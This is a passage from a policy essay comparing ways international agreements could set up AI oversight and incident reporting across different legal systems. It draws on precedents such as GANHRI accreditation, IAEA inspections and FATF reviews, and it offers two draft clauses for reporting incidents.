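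Anthropic itself thinks a pooled fund or governments should eventually pay for embedded evaluators, and it set a target of 15 December 2026 for proposing how governments could support them. A government could charge every large developer a fee, use the money to pay evaluators, and decide which developers they evaluate. Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do the work, although even a small group could take turns. Repeating some of the tests should be easier, since a second team can give the same model the same tasks. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, warned in October that repeating tests may require access to the model's weights, and that evaluators' methods still vary too much for easy comparison.

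A later experiment in Gujarat shows the risk of relying on measurement alone. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan doubled how often the regulator's own staff inspected a random group of factories, but *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The extra visits mostly went to factories that were not among the worst polluters, and the regulator tended to save its harshest penalties for extreme violations. More testing of AI models could have just as little effect if most of the results concern minor faults, or if nobody can act on the serious ones.

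## How international agreements can allow for different legal systems

A dangerous fault in an AI model may first show up in a Brazilian hospital, when the developer is in California and hospitals in Germany and Japan use the same model. Governments could agree to collect and share reports of such faults, but they would have to decide how far the agreement should dictate each country's institutions. They could require every country to set up the same kind of body, or specify a job and let each country choose who does it. They could also recognise one another's institutions without copying them, or give the job to an international organisation. Negotiators have tried all of these approaches in other fields.

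### Requiring the same body everywhere

The EU's rule that data protection authorities must have "complete independence" changed German institutions because the Court of Justice could enforce it. The same requirement had much less effect in Mexico, which accepted it in 2018 by joining a Council of Europe protocol that no international court can enforce against Mexico. In 2025 Mexico abolished its autonomous data protection institute and gave most of the institute's work to a ministry under the president.

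The same reform abolished Mexico's autonomous telecoms and competition regulators. Legislators were more careful with these two because Mexico's trade agreement with the United States and Canada has rules on both subjects, and its partners can retaliate. They amended the reform so that the replacement regulators would keep some technical independence. One country's experience is weak evidence, but it suggests that a required design lasts longer when other countries can penalize a government for abandoning it.

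Naming an office is much quicker than giving it powers. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each of its 193 members to have a national authority that deals with the treaty's organisation in The Hague, and nearly all have named one. Yet by 2021 only about 60% had reported passing all the basic legislation, such as criminal penalties for making chemical weapons.

An agreement that specifies in detail what institutions countries must have can exclude countries that would govern AI well through different ones. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, for example, the United States would struggle to join an agreement that required an independent AI commission with power to punish companies, because a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

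### Requiring a function

The Paris Principles on national human rights institutions are the best-known international standard that lets countries choose what kind of body to set up. Representatives of these institutions drew up the Principles in 1991, and the UN General Assembly endorsed them in 1993. Under the Principles, an institution needs a broad mandate in law, enough money, members from different parts of society and secure terms of office. It can be an ombudsman, as in Spain, a research institute, as in Germany, or a commission that investigates complaints, as in India.

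No country has to have a national human rights institution, but one that wants international standing can apply for accreditation to the Global Alliance of National Human Rights Institutions (GANHRI). According to the UN Human Rights Council, the reviewing committee consists of four accredited institutions, one from each of the alliance's regions. The committee gives an "A" for full compliance with the Paris Principles and a "B" for partial compliance. An "A" normally brings the right to speak at the Council. GANHRI's *Chart of the Status of National Institutions* (2024) listed 91 institutions with that grade.

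These reviews have been firm but slow in the case of India's commission. The committee first raised concerns about the commission in 2011, according to Front Line Defenders' *Joint Submission to GANHRI Regarding Review of the Accreditation Status* (2026). It postponed a decision in 2016, awarded an "A" in 2017, and postponed again in 2023 and 2024. In March 2025 it recommended a "B". The Wire reported that its reasons included police officers' part in the commission's investigations and the government's power to appoint a senior civil servant as the commission's secretary general.

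The Indian commission challenged the recommendation with support from its counterparts in Jordan, Ghana, Rwanda and Zimbabwe (Human Rights Watch, 2025). The alliance rejected the challenge that December, so the reviewers did not simply protect a fellow member. Another review was due in November 2026.

A government that dislikes one group of reviewers may look for a friendlier one. Official sources in India told ThePrint that bodies like GANHRI were "left-leaning Western institutions". In June 2026, the chair of India's human rights commission attended the first meeting of human rights bodies from the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include China, Russia and Iran. He stressed state sovereignty and non-interference at the meeting, according to IANS's *NHRC chief attends meeting of SCO member states* (2026).

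Egypt's council (NCHR) kept its "A" status in 2025, two years after the committee had postponed a decision. Eight human rights groups objected that the committee seemed to have relied on unpublished draft amendments. They point out in the Egyptian Human Rights Forum's *Civil Society Organizations Question GANHRI's Continued "A Status" Accreditation* that the council cannot visit prisons unannounced and that its prison visits fell from ten in 2022 to two in 2023. NCHR (2025) presented the decision as a sign of international confidence in its independence. If the groups are right, the committee gave the council credit for promised changes when it should have assessed its performance.

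The 2024 AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, also leaves the choice of oversight body to each party. Article 26 requires each party to have one or more effective mechanisms for overseeing compliance, which can be new or existing bodies. These must act independently and have the powers, expertise and money they need. Governments report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, and the convention has no equivalent of the accreditation committee.

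The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* showed 21 signatories in June 2026 but only one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member of the Council of Europe. Japan and the United States had signed, Brazil and China had not, and Germany took part only through the EU.

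Parties can also choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles to them directly. The EU will rely on its AI Act, while Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". This freedom probably helped attract signatures, but it makes the parties' promises hard to compare.

### Recognising a foreign institution

A country may be willing to recognise a legal institution that it does not want to adopt. In 1985 the Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH) concluded a convention on recognising foreign trusts. Suppose an English trustee holds shares in an Italian company and then goes bankrupt. Italian law has no English-style division of ownership, but under the convention an Italian court must treat the shares as a separate fund, which keeps them from the trustee's personal creditors. The court must also let the trustee sue on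 the trust's behalf. The convention covers trusts for a stated purpose, so it could in principle help a trust like Anthropic's to hold shares in Italy.

Four decades later, the HCCH lists 14 parties, including China for Hong Kong only. Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and Switzerland are among the civil-law countries that joined. France and the United States signed but never ratified, and Germany, Japan and Brazil have done neither.

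The convention had a wider effect in Italy than its drafters probably intended. Italians began to put Italian property into trusts governed by English or Jersey law, and many Italian courts accepted them. Lawyers thus made the trust part of ordinary Italian practice, although the legislature had never passed a general trust law.

Recognition requires confidence in the foreign institution, which can take years to establish. The United States and the EU first agreed in 1998 to rely on each other's inspections of medicine factories, but that part of the agreement stalled. They tried again in 2017, and in July 2019 American officials finished checking that every EU country's inspectorate was good enough.

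An AI agreement of this kind could let a Kenyan official rely on a British or Korean institute's test of a model, but a mistake in the test would affect every country that accepted the result.

### Giving the job to an international body

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons must accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each country declares its nuclear material. Inspectors then check the records, measure the material, and install seals and cameras. They can do this under any legal tradition, although each government has to keep accounts of its material and let the inspectors in.

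After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme, much of it at undeclared sites. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded with an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 countries have brought it into force, but Brazil has not. North Korea expelled inspectors in 2002 and again in 2009, and Iran suspended cooperation in 2025 after Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites.

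Inspectors would find AI harder to track than uranium. They can weigh uranium, and a country needs large plants to enrich it, whereas a thief can copy a model's weights in hours. Inspectors might find it easier to monitor the big data centres where developers train the most capable models.

The UN has given its AI body a much smaller task. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The members serve for three years in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise the evidence on the risks and opportunities of non-military AI, but they do not prescribe policies.

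Differences between legal systems hardly affect the panel, because no national court or agency has to act on its reports. But the panel cannot inspect a laboratory or demand a developer's test results, so its members have to rely on information that others choose to share.

### The same words in different courts

All these approaches need words that officials in different countries will apply in roughly the same way. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, examine whether AI principles for courts meet that condition. They compare guidance, court decisions and policy documents from the United States, Britain and Australia with those from China. Courts in all four countries want AI to be reliable, unbiased and transparent, but they mean different things by it:

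| Term | Common-law courts | Chinese courts |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | The output is accurate in this case, and the other side can check it | State-run systems give consistent results across the country |
| Bias | Unequal treatment violates a person's rights | Unequal results threaten social harmony |
| Transparency | The parties can find out about the use of AI and challenge it | Supervisors can see whether a judge followed the system |
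| Human oversight | A judge can overrule the software | A supervisor reviews a judge who departs from the software |

Faxin 2.0 is a software system backed by China's Supreme People's Court. If a judge drafts an award of damages outside the range in similar cases, the software warns the judge, logs the warning and can send the draft to a superior for review. The parties see only the final judgment and the judge's ordinary reasons. China could truthfully report that the system is transparent and under human oversight, even though the losing party learns nothing about what the software recommended.

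The contrast is less clear in practice. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the formula secret. Lim and Akdemir also acknowledge that researchers know little about how closely Chinese judges follow their software's recommendations.

The study is weaker evidence about legal traditions than it might seem. Lim and Akdemir left out France and Germany because they expect courts there to understand these terms much as common-law courts do, given their shared commitment to individual rights and the separation of powers. If so, a country's political system would matter more than whether it uses civil law. Lim and Akdemir argue against separating the two because court procedure is itself political. But the distinction matters to treaty drafters, because Germany and Australia could probably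 agree on a definition of transparency that China would reject.

Lim and Akdemir propose that every country joining an AI agreement file a "local meaning statement" explaining how it understands the main terms and which institutions put them into practice. Other countries could then check the statement against the country's practice. This would expose disagreements but might also legitimize them, because a government could define transparency as visibility to supervisors and then comply fully with its own definition.

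Lim and Akdemir also call for minimum common standards, which seem more valuable. A treaty could provide, for example, that people can see the software's recommendation in their case and object to it before the decision becomes final. Local statements could then set out the details.

### Chinese influence without transplants

Agreements about laws and regulators can miss other ways one country affects another's law. Keller (2025), in *From Legal Transplants to Policy Irritants*, argues that China's economic expansion changes its economic partners' legal systems, even though Chinese leaders say they have no wish to change them. He adapts Teubner's idea to define a "policy irritant" as a policy that a government adopts after seeing it elsewhere and that puts pressure on local law.

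Keller's example is the Madaraka Express, a Chinese-funded railway in Kenya. The policies behind it caused controversy because they clashed with parts of the legal system that many Kenyans value. The legal system withstood much of the pressure and sometimes forced changes to the policies. Keller concludes that people exaggerate the danger that Chinese economic power will cause a worldwide retreat from democracy, although one railway is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion.

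Vietnam's experience also suggests that the receiving country has a good deal of control. China was involved in work on a 2018 bill for special economic zones in Vietnam, but the legislature shelved it after protests over plans to let foreign investors lease land for up to 99 years. Erie and Do (2020), in *Law and Development Minus Legal Transplants*, argue that Chinese legal transplants depend on demand from the receiving country as well as on China's efforts.

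AI procurement could have similar effects. When a city buys a foreign surveillance system, the contract may determine who keeps the records and who is told about a failure. American suppliers can influence a country in this way as easily as Chinese ones. An agreement on incident reporting should therefore cover organisations that use AI as well as developers, and should prevent confidentiality clauses from blocking reports.

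### Two drafts of an incident-reporting clause

Suppose a group of countries wants an independent body in each of them to receive reports of serious AI incidents. They could define a serious incident as a death, a grave injury, a long interruption of an essential service, or a developer's loss of control over a model. Officials would find these easier to apply consistently than "unfairness" or "harm to society". A clause that specifies the form of the body might read:

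> Each party shall establish an AI Incident Commission of five members, who serve fixed six-year terms. The government may dismiss a member only for serious misconduct. Developers and users of AI, including public authorities, shall report serious incidents to the Commission within 15 days.

A clause that specifies the function might read:

> Developers and users of AI, including public authorities, shall report serious incidents within 15 days to a public body that each party chooses. That body must be able to obtain the records, publish its findings without anyone's consent, and alert an authority that can stop the AI system involved. Neither the organisation under investigation nor a ministry that promotes AI may instruct the body on a case.

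The two drafts would have different effects in Germany, Japan, Brazil and China:

| | Clause by form | Clause by function |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | A new commission that duplicates reporting under EU law | Existing authorities could do the job if ministers cannot instruct them on a case |
| Japan | A new commission, which Japan has experience of creating | Existing accident investigators could do the job with a wider mandate |
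| Brazil | A new body that the president would have to propose | Several regulators could share the job, with a risk of gaps |
| China | Easy to satisfy on paper | Fast reporting already exists, but the body would not be free to publish |

Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to a national authority, normally within 15 days. Developers of the most advanced models report to the EU's AI Office. The German government chose the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and telecoms, as its main authority for AI. Under the form clause, companies would have to report many incidents twice. The function clause would avoid this but reopen Germany's long argument about whether ministers may instruct regulators.

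Japan has had a Consumer Safety Investigation Commission since 2012. It studies the causes of accidents involving products and services, and its members work independently, although it is part of a government agency. The commission might not meet an agreement's requirements for the form of an institution, but with more technical staff it could probably investigate AI accidents. The legislature would have to create a duty to report them, since Japan's AI law has no penalties.

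Brazil's data protection authority already receives reports of data breaches, and its directors are hard to dismiss. The government could say that this authority, the health regulator and the central bank together cover AI incidents. That would formally satisfy the function clause, but an incident in which a model helped someone sabotage a water system might fall outside all three mandates. A careful drafter would require one body to accept every report and pass it on.

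Since November 2025, China has generally required network operators to report significant cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or one hour for critical infrastructure. The Cyberspace Administration can obtain records and stop a service, but it operates under the Communist Party's leadership and could hardly publish a finding against the police without permission. China would therefore fail the function clause if anyone checked. It could meet the form clause by appointing five commissioners for six years, even if the Party still controlled their careers.

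International standards against money laundering already allow for differences between countries. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets them, expects each country to have a central unit that receives reports of suspicious payments and can operate independently, but it lets governments choose where to put the unit. Germany's is in the customs service, Japan's is in the national police, and Brazil and China have attached theirs to their central banks.

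This freedom let countries with very different legal systems join the same arrangement, but it did not ensure that their units worked well. The German unit fell badly behind, and in 2021 prosecutors searched the finance ministry while investigating whether the unit had failed to pass on reports. In Brazil, the unit flagged unusual payments involving a former aide to one of Jair Bolsonaro's sons. Bolsonaro, by then president, moved the unit to the central bank in 2019, saying that this would keep it out of politics.

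### Whether flexibility invites evasion

Katerina Linos and Tom Pegram's *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (2016) provides the best evidence that governments exploit flexible wording. It examines 22 safeguards for human rights institutions in 107 countries. Researchers usually struggle to separate the effect of vague wording from the effect of a controversial subject, because negotiators tend to be vague where they disagree. The Paris Principles allow a better test because governments had almost no chance to weaken the controversial parts.

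Democracies and authoritarian governments both followed the firm requirements closely, but authoritarian governments ignored tasks that the principles left optional or put less effort into them. One optional power was hearing complaints from individuals, which Linos and Pegram found particularly useful in a 2017 article because it helps an institution win public support. They also found that formal safeguards made institutions more effective even under authoritarian governments.

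These results are a strong reason to be wary of phrases like "appropriate measures", but not a reason to stop countries from choosing which body receives the reports. The function clause leaves that choice to each country while setting strict requirements for what the body must be able to do. The form clause omits the power to obtain records, so a government could create a fully independent commission that learns almost nothing.

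Defenders of flexible agreements reply that reviewers can test whether a body does its job. The FATF does this by rating a country's laws separately from their results. In 2022 it reported that 76% of the countries it had assessed had satisfactory laws, up from 36% in 2012, but that results were much weaker, so its reviewers could evidently distinguish the two. The FATF also publishes a list of countries with serious weaknesses, which gives governments a strong reason to act on its reviews. Economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2021 that being listed reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national income. No AI agreement has a comparable penalty.

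Peer reviewers can also be too trusting. In 2007 a team of foreign nuclear regulators visited Japan, where the safety agency belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The team considered the agency independent in practice and suggested making this clearer in the law. A parliamentary inquiry into the 2011 Fukushima disaster blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator.

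AI reviewers should therefore rely less on interviews and statutes than that team did. They could send a trial report and time the response, or check whether incidents known from newspapers and lawsuits appear in the official records. Because many countries use the same models, reviewers could also compare reports across countries. If a fault produces dozens of reports in Germany and Brazil but none in a third country with millions of users, reviewers should ask why, though the reason may only be that people there don't know how to report it.

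The World Health Organization (WHO) already has some of these powers for disease outbreaks. Each country chooses an office to send it reports, but the WHO can also use reports from unofficial sources and ask a government to confirm them. On 31 December 2019, its staff found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health commission. They asked China about it the next day and received information on 3 January. The WHO could use outside sources to prompt an official answer, but it could not ensure that the answer was complete.

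For countries with reasonably honest officials, letting each government choose the investigating body, subject to firm duties and outside tests, looks better than requiring a commission. Neither approach would create an independent investigator in China. Negotiators who want China to join could waive the rule on instructions for incidents inside the country and insist on a narrower duty to warn other governments about faults in models that people use abroad. German hospitals would benefit from a prompt warning about a faulty Chinese model even if nobody in Beijing could publish a finding against the police.
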